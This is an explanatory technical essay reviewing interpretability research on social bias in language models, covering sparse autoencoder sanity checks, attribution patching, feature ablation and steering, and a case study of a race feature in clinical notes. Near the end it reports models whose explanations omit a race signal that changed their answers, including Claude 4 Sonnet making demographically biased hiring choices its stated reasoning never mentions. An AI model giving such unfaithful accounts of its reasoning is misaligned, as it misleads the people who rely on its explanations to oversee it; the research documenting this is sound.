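Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data that they built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active in each example, and some were much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs recovered almost entirely the most frequent features. If the same holds in language models, SAEs may be especially likely to miss features for small religious groups or for rare stereotypes.

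They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting what the SAEs could learn. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well automatic labels predicted activations, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts such as the country of a city. SAEs with fixed random directions did worse at editing, scoring about 0.6.

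The restricted version still had much room to learn. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a new direction, and the rest of the SAE was free to adapt. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. A high label score does not show that an SAE found the concepts the model uses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, reporting that SAEs often received similar label scores whether researchers trained them on a normal language model or on one with random weights.

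Both baselines would be useful for the religion study. Researchers could train an SAE with near-random directions on Gemma and repeat the overlap count. If Islam still came first, its lead would not depend on a particular set of learned directions and would probably reflect a similarity already present in the model's activations. If Islam also came first in a model with random weights, the lead could not be an association learned from text. It might come from the choice of terms or how the tokenizer splits them.

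*Position* (2025) argues that the strength of SAEs is in finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, and gives fairness audits as an example. It accepts that they may be worse than other methods at acting on a concept that researchers already have in mind. This distinction seems right for this problem. Researchers can count continuations to test directly whether a model writes more crimes for a man leaving a mosque. But an SAE might suggest that the openings differ in how strongly they activate a feature for police statements or for foreign news, a new hypothesis that researchers could then test by changing the feature.

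### Controls for a steering claim about a group

Suppose someone claims that a feature for Islam makes a model write about crime. To test this, we could add the feature while the model continues a neutral opening, "A man left the building and". Without steering, 32 of 1,000 continuations mention a crime. The table gives invented results for three directions, all added at the same lengths:

| Crimes per 1,000 continuations | Weak | Medium | Strong |
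|---|---|---|---|
| Islam feature | 36 | 58 | 21 |
| Christianity feature | 34 | 50 | 19 |
| Random directions | 33 | 46 | 18 |
| *Share of coherent text, all three* | 97% | 90% | 35% |

A feature should be tested at several strengths, including values it reaches on ordinary text. A researcher who tried only the strong setting would conclude that the Islam feature reduces crime in the text, while a single weak setting could suggest that it has no effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that between 2.7 and 46 per cent of the selected features, depending on the layer, did not respond at any tested strength.

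At medium strength, the Islam feature adds 26 crimes per 1,000 and random directions add 14, so more than half of the feature's increase could come from just disturbing the model. Any one random direction might be unusual, so the feature should be compared with dozens that change the length and angle of the model's vectors about as much as it does.

Steering with another group's feature, Christianity, adds 18 per 1,000. This is 8 per 1,000 fewer than the Islam feature adds, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about −12 to 28. The test would need roughly 6,100 continuations for each feature before the interval around a difference of this size excluded zero. The two features should also come from the same layer and have similar output scores. If the Christianity feature barely affected the text, the Islam feature would look special only because it was easier to steer.

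Crimes become rarer in the strong setting because most of the text is no longer a story, so the test needs a measure of coherence. The Qwen results show that checking for repeated words isn't enough. The researchers should also measure how varied the vocabulary is and read a sample of the text. Reporting crimes only for the coherent continuations would not solve the problem, because steering may make some kinds of story incoherent more often than others.

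The same steering should leave responses to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a soup recipe or an explanation of a car engine, largely unchanged. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in base models and in models with further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the base models, as intended, but in the models with further training it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. A lower bias score in an instruction-tuned model could therefore mean that the model had become worse at answering while its preference between the groups stayed the same.

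## Choosing features by association or by effect

Every test in the previous section starts from a feature. Researchers usually choose one by association, looking for features that activate on text about a group, as Simbeck and Mahran did with sentences such as "This is a mosque". They can also choose by effect, looking for features that change a stereotyped answer, regardless of what text activates them. Two recent studies suggest that the choice matters because the two methods often find different features.

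### Where the answer is readable, and where it has influence

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It used MBBQ, a version of the BBQ question set in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish that covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race or religion. In one story, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the grandson struggles with the app. When asked who was uncomfortable using the phone, Llama correctly chose the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish but chose the grandfather in Dutch.

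To find where such answers can be detected from the activations, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe at each layer. Each input contained the story, the question, and either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The probe predicted which answer was included, using the activations averaged over all the tokens. Probes did best near the middle of each model, with a macro-F1 of 0.845 in Llama and about 0.9 in the other two. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5.

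This result doesn't establish that the model holds the stereotype, because the stereotyped answer in these stories is also the wrong one. A probe could succeed by detecting that "grandfather" contradicts the story, even if the model associated nothing in particular with old people. Stories in which the grandfather is the one who struggles would test this, since the wrong answer would then go against the stereotype. If the same probe still picked out the wrong answer, it would be detecting errors rather than the stereotype.

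To find where activations influence the answer, the researchers used *attribution patching*, a fast estimate of a slower method called activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts: a "clean" one that should lead to the correct answer, and a "corrupted" one that invites the stereotyped answer. The researcher then copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient:

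$$\mathrm{Attr}(\ell)=\nabla_{h_\ell^{\text{corr}}}m\cdot\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}-h_\ell^{\text{corr}}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest competitor. If the gradient is $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ and the clean activation minus the corrupted one is $(0.5,\,-0.3)$, then copying the clean activation into the corrupted run should raise $m$ by about $0.40+0.18=0.58$. The attribution formula for a single feature, given earlier, works the same way but compares the feature's actual value with zero.

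In all three models, the estimated influence of the activations was highest at the last layer, but the probe read the answer best at an earlier layer. The distance between the two layers was 36 per cent of the model's depth in Qwen, 48 per cent in Gemma and 53 per cent in Llama.

But the method almost guarantees a late peak. After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the output matrix remain, so replacing the last token's vector there replaces the whole prediction. At earlier layers, the last token can still collect information from the rest of the corrupted prompt, which would undo part of the change. The gap therefore mainly reflects where the probe did best. Running the same analysis on harmless questions, such as which of two people wore a red coat, would show whether the result is specific to stereotypes.

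The estimates can also be far off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared them with the true effects, measured by activation patching, for attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. For the five heads with the largest true effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was between 20 and 53 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the task. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

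Most of this error came from how the later layers responded to the change, which a straight-line estimate can't capture. *AtP\** (2024) describes a related problem in attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change could redirect the head. Attribution is useful for shortlisting components, but researchers then need to ablate or patch them.

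### Matching labels, unpredictable effects

Tumurchuluun and colleagues next looked for individual features in four suites of SAEs, each covering the layers of one model. Using stories that did not contain the answer, they compared each feature's activation on the stereotyped answer, such as "grandfather", with its activation on the alternative, "grandson". For each category, they kept the three features that best separated the two answers at each layer and type of activation.

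Neuronpedia had labels for 139 of the features from one suite, Llama-Scope, and 123 of those labels matched the category the researchers had used to find the feature. The disability features included groups for autism, psychosis and depression. These matches don't show that the features affect stereotypes, because comparing activations on "grandfather" and "grandson" is a good way to find features about age whether or not they affect any stereotype.

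The researchers then ablated the features one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES in English, Spanish and Dutch. For disability, ablation raised the bias score by an average of 0.280 in Llama-Scope and lowered it by an average of 0.090 in Gemma-Scope, which is a suite for a different model. In Llama-Multi, a second suite for the same Llama model, the average effect for disability was about zero, so the apparent effect of Llama's disability features depends on which suite a researcher uses.

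Across all categories, the effects were small on average:

| SAE suite | Features active per token | Average change in bias | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 of 32,768 | −0.055 | 9.6% |
| Qwen-Multi | 26,893 of 32,768 | −0.0008 | 4.3% |
| Gemma-Scope | 158 of 16,384 | −0.016 | 3.1% |
| Llama-Multi | 10,827 of 32,768 | +0.0002 | 1.8% |

Each test covered one feature and one type of bias, and the last column gives the share of tests that found a significant reduction. Tumurchuluun and colleagues call these results "nominally significant", which usually means that they were not corrected for the number of tests. If no ablation had any effect, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would still find a significant reduction 2.5 per cent of the time. Llama-Scope's share is almost four times that rate, Gemma-Scope's is slightly above it, and Llama-Multi's is below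 it. If the tests were one-sided, the rate expected by chance would be 5 per cent, and only Llama-Scope's share would exceed it.

The weak results for the two multilingual suites are unsurprising. In Qwen-Multi, 82 per cent of the dictionary's features are active on an average token, so ablating one leaves almost 27,000 others active.

Llama-Scope's result might be partly an artefact of how the researchers ablated features. The formula given earlier changes one feature and keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Tumurchuluun and colleagues instead replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the feature:

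$$\hat h=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(h)\odot m_f\big)$$

The mask $m_f$ sets feature $f$ to zero. Hoang and colleagues compared the result with the SAE's full reconstruction. If they had used the untouched model as the baseline, every measured change would also have included the effect of the SAE's errors, which would be much the same for all features at a layer.

Neither a feature's layer nor its similarity to a word in the model's vocabulary helped much to predict whether ablating the feature would raise or lower bias. None of the 2,480 features tested had a consistent effect across social categories, so there was no sign of a general stereotype feature, but noisy measurements would also make effects look inconsistent.

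### Ranking the same features in two ways

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared association and effect more directly by ranking the features of one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, by each. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and told it to write a label after each item. The labels were races or genders for names, and races, genders or levels of education for professions.

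Shan and Mueller wanted to reduce a model's stereotyping without damaging its ability to recognise demographic cues. Asking a model to assign a race to a name tests that ability, while asking it to assign a race to "janitor" tests for a stereotype, because the word contains no information about any particular person's race.

They measured a feature's effect as its *indirect effect*, the change in the log-probability of the model's answer $y$ when they set the feature to zero:

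$$\mathrm{IE}(T,f)=\log p(y\mid f)-\log p\big(y\mid \mathrm{do}(f=0)\big)$$

$T$ is the task, and "do" means the researcher sets the value. If the model gives "White" a probability of 0.6 and ablation lowers it to 0.3, the indirect effect is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Calculating this exactly for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated it by averaging gradients at several points between zero and the feature's actual activation.

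To measure association, they computed the correlation between a feature's activation and whether the model chose a given label (1 if it did, 0 if not). A feature that was active on names the model labelled "Black" and inactive on other names would score close to 1. They then ablated the 100 highest-ranked features in each layer, using one ranking at a time.

They measured bias by how far the labels for each profession were from a reference distribution:

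$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race and gender, the reference $R$ gives every label an equal share. A model that labels every engineer male scores 1 on gender, and a model that labels three in four engineers male scores 0.19. For education, the reference comes from US labour statistics, since some jobs require a degree.

| Features ablated | Change in name accuracy | Change in profession bias |
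|---|---|---|
| Race, by effect | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race, by correlation | +0.3% | +23.6% |
| Gender, by effect | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Gender, by correlation | +0.2% | −4.4% |
| Education, by effect | – | +75.5% |
| Education, by correlation | – | −30.7% |

Shan and Mueller selected the race and gender features in this table using names, then tested them on professions. Removing the race features with the largest effects cut racial bias by a third, but removing the features most correlated with race, meaning those that respond most to Black or White names, increased it.

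The reduction in racial bias came almost entirely from features that a search by association would have missed. When Shan and Mueller ablated only the high-effect features that were not on the correlation list, bias fell by 32.4 per cent, nearly as much as before. Ablating only the features on both lists raised it by 96 per cent.

Education gave the opposite result. After Shan and Mueller removed the high-effect features, the model gave almost everyone a bachelor's degree. It had previously split teachers between bachelor's and master's degrees, but afterwards it always gave them a bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", because the model falls back on a common answer when it loses information about the particular job.

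Removing the correlated features spread the answers out, which brought them closer to the labour statistics overall but made some of them worse. The model now gave 12 per cent of teachers only a high-school education, and the share of lawyers with a doctoral-level degree fell from 100 to 43 per cent.

The race result has a weakness too. A name such as "Ming" gives the model strong evidence for a label, while "janitor" creates only a weak preference. Any disturbance to the model could change weak preferences more easily than strong ones, which would reduce bias and leave name accuracy almost intact. The results include no ablation of equally active random features, so we can't rule this out.

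A further test with sentences about gender and occupations makes this concern more serious. When a pronoun went against the usual gender for the job, the unmodified model chose the right person 69.6 per cent of the time. Ablating the features chosen by effect raised this to 79.6 per cent, and ablating the correlated features raised it to 78.6 per cent, a difference of only two or three of the 240 such sentences in the test. If high-effect features were specifically responsible for gender stereotypes, removing them should have helped much more than removing the correlated ones.

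### Why the strongest features did not mention groups

Shan and Mueller looked up what activated the race and gender features with the largest effects. The five they describe respond to numbers and periods of time, dates, programming symbols, scientific methods and computer code. None responds to a racial group or a gender. They attribute this to the model having learned to associate formal and technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups.

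A simpler explanation is that these features help the model follow the instructions. The prompt asks for exactly eight lines, each with a word, a dash and a label. The indirect effect measures how much a feature raises the probability of the label the model chose, without comparing that probability with those of the other labels. A feature that keeps the model writing in this format could raise the probability of "White" after "editor" and "Black" after "janitor". Such a feature would rank highly even if it had no influence on which race the model chose.

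Some of the results support this explanation. Ablating high-effect features raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the output is under another language model, by an average of 30 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for correlated features. When Shan and Mueller put the label before the word instead of after it, ablation increased racial bias and reduced name accuracy. However, removing one set of features cut racial bias by 34.2 per cent and raised perplexity by only 3.4 per cent, so damaged formatting cannot fully explain that reduction.

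The ranking would be more informative if it used the difference between two labels' log-probabilities, such as $\log p(\text{White})-\log p(\text{Black})$. A feature that raised both equally would then score zero.

The same approach would improve a search that starts from words such as "mosque". To explain a gap between "A man left the mosque and" and "A man left the church and", a feature has to differ between the openings *and* affect the continuation. Attribution patching combines the two:

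$$c_i=\big(z_i^{\text{mosque}}-z_i^{\text{church}}\big)\,(g\cdot d_i)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the score for a crime word minus the score for a neutral word, computed on the church opening. Consider three invented features:

- A mosque feature is 3 units more active on the first opening but has no effect on the score. Its contribution is $3\times0=0$.
- A storytelling feature raises the score by 0.5 per unit but is equally active on both openings. Its contribution is $0\times0.5=0$.
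- A feature for foreign news is only 0.4 units more active after "mosque" but also raises the score by 0.5 per unit. Its contribution is $0.4\times0.5=0.2$.

A search by group words would rank the mosque feature first, and a search by effect alone could not distinguish the storytelling feature from the news feature. Only the news feature contributes to the gap, and its label might not mention religion. The result is still an estimate, so the researcher would have to check it by ablating the feature and counting the continuations again.

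### When ablation changes almost nothing

Sometimes neither kind of search finds a component whose removal has much effect. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 Small for neurons that were much more active when a stereotyped word completed a sentence than when its opposite or an unrelated word did. Ablating 300 of them one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by an average of no more than 0.03 per cent, and the largest reduction was 0.71 per cent. In 41 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the part of the model, ablation made the stereotyped word more likely.

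The way D'Souza ranked the neurons may explain part of this. The score was a ratio of activations, and the highest was 707,766. An activation of 0.7 divided by one of 0.000001 gives 700,000, so a neuron could rank first because it barely activated on the other words, even if it was too weak to affect the output.

A second experiment avoided this problem. D'Souza trained probes to distinguish stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones and identified about 400 neurons that the probes depended on. Without these neurons, the probes did no better than guessing. But ablating them in the models barely changed which sentences the models preferred. The share of pairs in which the model favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 58.2 to 57.7 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B and from 56.0 to 55.9 per cent in GPT-2.

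D'Souza attributes the small effect of ablation to redundancy, since many neurons add similar information to the residual stream and enough remains after some are removed. But a probe could already detect the stereotype signal with 73 per cent accuracy in GPT-2's word vectors before the first layer, where attention has not yet connected the group with the adjective. The probe must be using the words themselves, for example because insulting adjectives are more common in the stereotyped sentences. The model might never use that information to choose between sentences, in which case ablation would have little effect even without redundancy.

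To see why a single ablation can't distinguish them, suppose a model's score for a crime word is the larger of two feature activations, $\max(a,b)$, with $a=1.0$ and $b=0.9$. Ablating $a$ reduces the score only to 0.9. Ablating $b$ leaves it at 1.0, as would ablating a feature that has nothing to do with the score. Attribution doesn't help, because the gradient for $b$ is also zero. Ablating $b$ has an effect only once $a$ has been ablated, when it reduces the score from 0.9 to zero.

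In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Removing all three changes the original logit margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

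Gong and colleagues proved that measurements on the intact model can fail to tell a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component. Their solution is to measure each component's effect twice, before and after removing a set $S$ of main components:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal E(\text{ablating } u \text{ after removing } S)-\mathcal E(\text{ablating } u \text{ alone})$$

$\mathcal E$ is the size of the change in the output. This score separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best score from the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the method depends on knowing which main components to remove.

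*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for an alternative to the backup explanation, that the compensating components were active all along, partly cancelling the main one's effect. If one neuron adds 5 to a score and a second neuron, which responds to the first, subtracts 2, the total is 3. Ablating the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by only 3 and the test understates the first neuron's contribution of 5.

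To test this, they gradually weakened the main signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true. A backup's response would stay flat until it switched on, while a constant counterweight's response would change in a straight line. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a clear straight-line response, and 52 of these were counterweights.

Counterweights could also explain why ablating a feature sometimes increases bias, as in the work by Tumurchuluun and colleagues. A feature might be active whenever the model represents a stereotype but push the answer away from it. Nobody has tested whether the features in that work do this, but if they do, choosing features by association would be especially risky.

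Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) may have had the same problem in *Fairness Pruning*. They chose the neurons whose activation changed most when a prompt named a different group, ignoring whether each neuron increased or reduced bias. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the five most responsive neurons for religion lowered the BBQ religion score on questions without enough information to answer from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent, but removing 40 raised it to 6.67 per cent.

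The generated text was just as hard to predict. After the prompt "A Sikh man boarded the plane. The passengers felt", the original model wrote about a terrorist and an attack. With the top five religion neurons removed, it no longer wrote about violence, but it described passengers who felt threatened by the man's appearance and had him removed from the flight.

Results were more consistent when researchers chose neurons for pushing a model towards a particular stereotyped answer. In *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find small sets of neurons that helped BERT models fill in the missing group in stereotyped sentences. Suppressing these neurons substantially reduced the bias, which shows that redundancy does not always prevent ablation from working. But they selected the neurons for their effect on fill-in-the-blank sentences,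 so the result may not extend to stories that a model writes freely.

If ablating a feature left the gap between the mosque and church openings unchanged, a researcher should first train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe could still distinguish the openings, the information would still be present in other features or in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The researcher would then remove larger groups of features, with matched controls as before, and measure the gap after each removal.

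The test also needs enough continuations to detect the effect of an ablation. In the invented example with 1,000 continuations of each opening, the gap was 31 crimes per 1,000. Repeating the test after ablation would measure the change in that gap with a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 per 1,000, so an ablation that halved the gap could easily appear to have had no effect.

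## Following one race feature from clinical notes to generated text

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, applied nearly all the steps described so far to a single feature. They found it in hospital notes, looked up the words that activate it, steered two models with it and then ablated it. The feature activates on mentions of Black patients, but also on text about prison, gunshot wounds and cocaine. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features that Google had trained on the base versions.

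### Finding the feature

The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records. Ahsan and Wallace took one summary for each adult patient who had reported being Black or white and ran each summary through the model up to a middle layer. For each feature, they kept the highest activation in the note. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these 16,000 numbers. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero, leaving a short list of useful features.

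In both models, the feature with the largest weight responds to references to African-American ethnicity. That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. AUROC here is the probability that the feature activates more strongly on a randomly chosen Black patient's note than on a randomly chosen white patient's, so guessing would score 0.5.

Only 4.3 per cent of the notes mention race, which suggests that the feature also picks up indirect cues. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the patients were Black. Suppose the feature ranks every note that calls a patient Black above all the others, and is useless on the rest. If $p$ is the share of Black patients' notes that state their race, then

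$$\mathrm{AUROC}=p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12(1+p).$$

If half the patients were Black and only their notes mentioned race, $p$ would be 8.6 per cent and the AUROC 0.54, well below both results. If only a tenth were Black, $p$ could be as high as 43 per cent and the AUROC about 0.72, so explicit mentions could fully explain both results. Repeating the calculation on notes that never mention race would show how much the indirect cues contribute.

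A feature can also predict race without being about race. The next four features on the smaller model's list concern medication interactions, diagnoses and procedures, conditions of old age such as dementia, and people with authority or expertise, such as doctors.

### New labels for hospital text

Neuronpedia's labels are based on general text, and some made little sense for hospital notes. One feature in the smaller model is labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and the texts on the site that activate it most are about replacing things such as drives. In the discharge summaries, it was often active on heart valve replacements. Another feature, labeled as being about highway development, was active on "bypass", which in these notes usually means a new route for blood.

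Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write a new label for each feature, using ten passages from the notes that strongly activated the feature and ten that did not activate it. They scored each label by testing whether it could distinguish passages that activated the feature, even weakly, from passages that didn't. The vehicle feature's new label describes medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves or other devices.

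The new label is more useful for reading hospital notes, but it isn't a better description of the feature in all text. The feature probably responds to replacing a part, in a car or a heart. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent crime in news articles might respond mainly to injuries in emergency department notes. Anyone auditing a medical system for crime associations would need to check the feature's activations on both kinds of text.

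Relabelling can also make a description too narrow. One feature in the larger model received a label about patients who are Russian or speak Russian, but Ahsan and Wallace checked it by hand and found that it responded to ethnicity more broadly.

### Prison, gunshots and cocaine

For each model, Ahsan and Wallace show ten passages from the notes that strongly activate the race feature. For the smaller model, four state that the patient is Black, three describe pregnancy complications, and three mention prison, a shooting or cocaine. For the larger model, four state the patient's race, three mention fibroids (benign growths in the womb), and three mention gunshot wounds.

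The pregnancy complications and fibroids are more common among Black patients, which suggests that the feature may track how likely the patient is to be Black, given whatever evidence the note contains. If so, "incarcerated" activates it because the model has learned that imprisonment is statistically associated with being Black in America. The model would then be inferring race from imprisonment. The more worrying stereotype is the reverse inference, from race to crime, and a model could make one inference without making the other.

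The people in the passages also have different roles. In one, a man has gunshot wounds from an altercation with the police. In another, the patient's son is in prison. Neither patient is described as having committed a crime, so the feature may be responding to circumstances that texts often associate with Black Americans, including being a victim of violence.

Some of the activations could also come from earlier words in the notes, such as "African-American" several lines above "cocaine". Researchers could test this by changing the patient's stated race to white, or deleting it, and checking whether "cocaine" still activates the feature. They could also measure what fraction of all mentions of cocaine activate it, which ten selected passages can't show.

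The pattern appears in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as well as in Gemma. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that is active on mentions of Black patients, on cocaine abuse and on a patient who had been in jail for armed robbery. The armed robbery passage is the clearest link to a crime committed by the patient. They did not report steering or ablating this feature, so its effect on the model's text is unknown.

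### Steering towards "belligerent"

To test whether the feature affects output, Ahsan and Wallace gave the Gemma models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. While the model ran, they raised the race feature, number $r$ in the dictionary, by a fraction $\alpha$ of the strongest activation of any feature on that input:

$$z'_r=z_r+\alpha\,z_{\max},\qquad h'=Wz'+b$$

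$W$ and $b$ turn the edited code back into a vector for the rest of the model. They repeated the test with a feature for white patients:

| Model | Feature raised | Layer | $\alpha$ | Answers naming that race | Change in "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | 12 | 0.03 | 100% | +51 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | 19 | 0.03 | 80% | −1 point |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | 20 | 0.06 | 78% | +80 points |
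| Gemma-2-9B | White | 31 | 0.9 | 100% | +9 points |

These are huge effects, but the way the researchers chose $\alpha$ affects what they mean. On 100 other summaries, they tried values from 0.01 to 5 and computed

$$\frac{\text{share of "Yes" answers}}{\text{perplexity}}.$$

Dividing by perplexity penalises strengths that ruin the output. But the numerator, the share of "Yes" answers, is the result the experiment set out to measure. Suppose one strength gives 30 per cent "Yes" answers at a perplexity of 10, and a stronger setting gives 70 per cent at a perplexity of 20. The ratios are 0.030 and 0.035, so the stronger setting would be chosen even though its text is much less natural.

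The researchers chose $\alpha$ using separate summaries, so they couldn't pick a strength that happened to work on the test cases. But this doesn't make the strength typical of normal use. The increases of 51 and 80 points therefore show how much the feature can change the answers when researchers choose $\alpha$ to produce many "Yes" answers.

Ahsan and Wallace describe the test with the white feature as the same experiment, so they presumably tuned it in the same way. That would make the comparison fairer, because the steering strength for both features would have been chosen to favour "Yes" answers. However, if no strength increases a feature's "Yes" answers, tuning by the ratio selects the strength with the lowest perplexity, so one feature could be steered strongly and another weakly. The white feature was at least steered strongly enough that most answers named the patient as white.

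A bigger problem is that Ahsan and Wallace steered the two features at different layers. They could not find a middle-layer feature that was active only on white as a race, because the candidates also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell". They used later layers for that feature, which leave the model less computation to turn a change in race into a judgement about behaviour. A fairer test would steer both features at the same layer and choose each steering strength by how often the model names the intended race, without looking at the belligerence answers. It would also need the matched random directions described earlier.

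Even a small $\alpha$ can add a lot, because it is a fraction of the strongest feature's activation on the input. If that activation is 2,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.03 adds 60. This could be more than the race feature ever reaches on the words "African-American", or much less, so it is more useful to compare the amount added with the race feature's activation on those words.

It is also unclear what the steering added. The feature is active on gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so raising it might have the same effect as adding a violent incident to the patient's history. The smaller model has another feature whose label describes the term "African" used for a patient's ethnicity. If that feature isn't active on violence, a similar rise in "Yes" answers when steering with it would be stronger evidence that the model associates being Black with belligerence.

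The feature could also affect the answer indirectly, because the prompt told the model to write "Race:" and the patient's race before answering the question. Once the steered model had written "African American", it could use those words when choosing between "Yes" and "No". Removing that instruction would show how much of the effect depends on the model writing the race first.

### Reasons that leave out race

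Ahsan and Wallace also prompted the models to explain their answers. They searched the steered models' explanations for words such as "African", "Black" and "racial", and found none. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "No" to "Yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

The explanations therefore omitted something that had changed the answers. But the models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving reasons, so the reasons could not have affected the answers. The test shows that explanations written after a decision can be misleading, which is a weaker result than showing the same for reasoning written before a decision. The researchers also created the cause artificially by changing the activations directly.

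Karvonen and Marks (2025) avoided both problems in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to reason about a CV before deciding whether to interview the candidate, and changed only the clues to the candidate's race and gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's demographics, but race or gender never appeared as a factor in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found this bias by comparing the model's decisions, and would have missed it if they had only read its stated reasons.

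### Ablating the feature in short patient descriptions

Ablation tests what the feature does in normal use better than steering does, because it removes only activation that is already there. Ahsan and Wallace had the models invent one-line descriptions of patients with a given condition, including the patient's race. They sampled 500 descriptions for each condition, then repeated this with an instruction to avoid stereotyped demographics, and again with the race feature set to zero. For cocaine, they specified a "history of cocaine abuse" in the prompt, because the models mostly refused to describe someone who currently used it.

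| Condition | Model | Black patients, no change | With anti-bias instruction | With feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

For cocaine abuse, ablating the feature reduced the share of Black patients by 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval about 37 to 47). The feature was at its ordinary strength before the researchers removed it, so this is the study's best evidence that it affects generated text in normal use.

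But the result may have little to do with cocaine. The share of Black patients was at least 85 per cent for all three conditions, and Ahsan and Wallace chose these conditions because each strongly activates the feature. The comparison lacks a condition with no particular connection to race, such as a broken ankle. If 80 per cent of patients with broken ankles were Black, the model would be generating Black patients for most descriptions, and cocaine would make little difference.

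The same comparison would help interpret the ablation. If the feature simply makes the model more likely to write "Black", removing it would reduce the share of Black patients for every condition. If removing it had almost no effect on descriptions of broken ankles, that would be better evidence that the feature connects cocaine with race. For this kind of ablation, the baseline should be the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the untouched model.

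The task also tests how the model infers race from a history of cocaine abuse. Even if 88 per cent of the patients it invents with that history are Black, the model might rarely mention cocaine when asked to invent a Black patient. Measuring that would require asking for Black and white patients with no condition specified and counting mentions of drug abuse.

### Ablation on real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next tested tasks closer to medical practice. They made two versions of each real hospital summary, one describing the patient as African-American and the other as white, and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. For cocaine abuse, they used 437 notes about male patients that contained the word "cocaine" but not "cocaine abuse". In another task, from the Q-Pain dataset, the models decided whether to give pain medication to patients who should all have received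 it.

They measured the gap between the two versions in logits:

$$\Delta=\big(\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}}\big)_{\text{Black}}-\big(\ell_{\text{Yes}}-\ell_{\text{No}}\big)_{\text{white}}$$

The ablation covered every feature whose new label concerned race or ethnicity, after false matches were removed by hand. This left seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

| Task | Model | Gap before ablation | Reduction in gap | Change in overall Yes/No score |
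|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.15 | none | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
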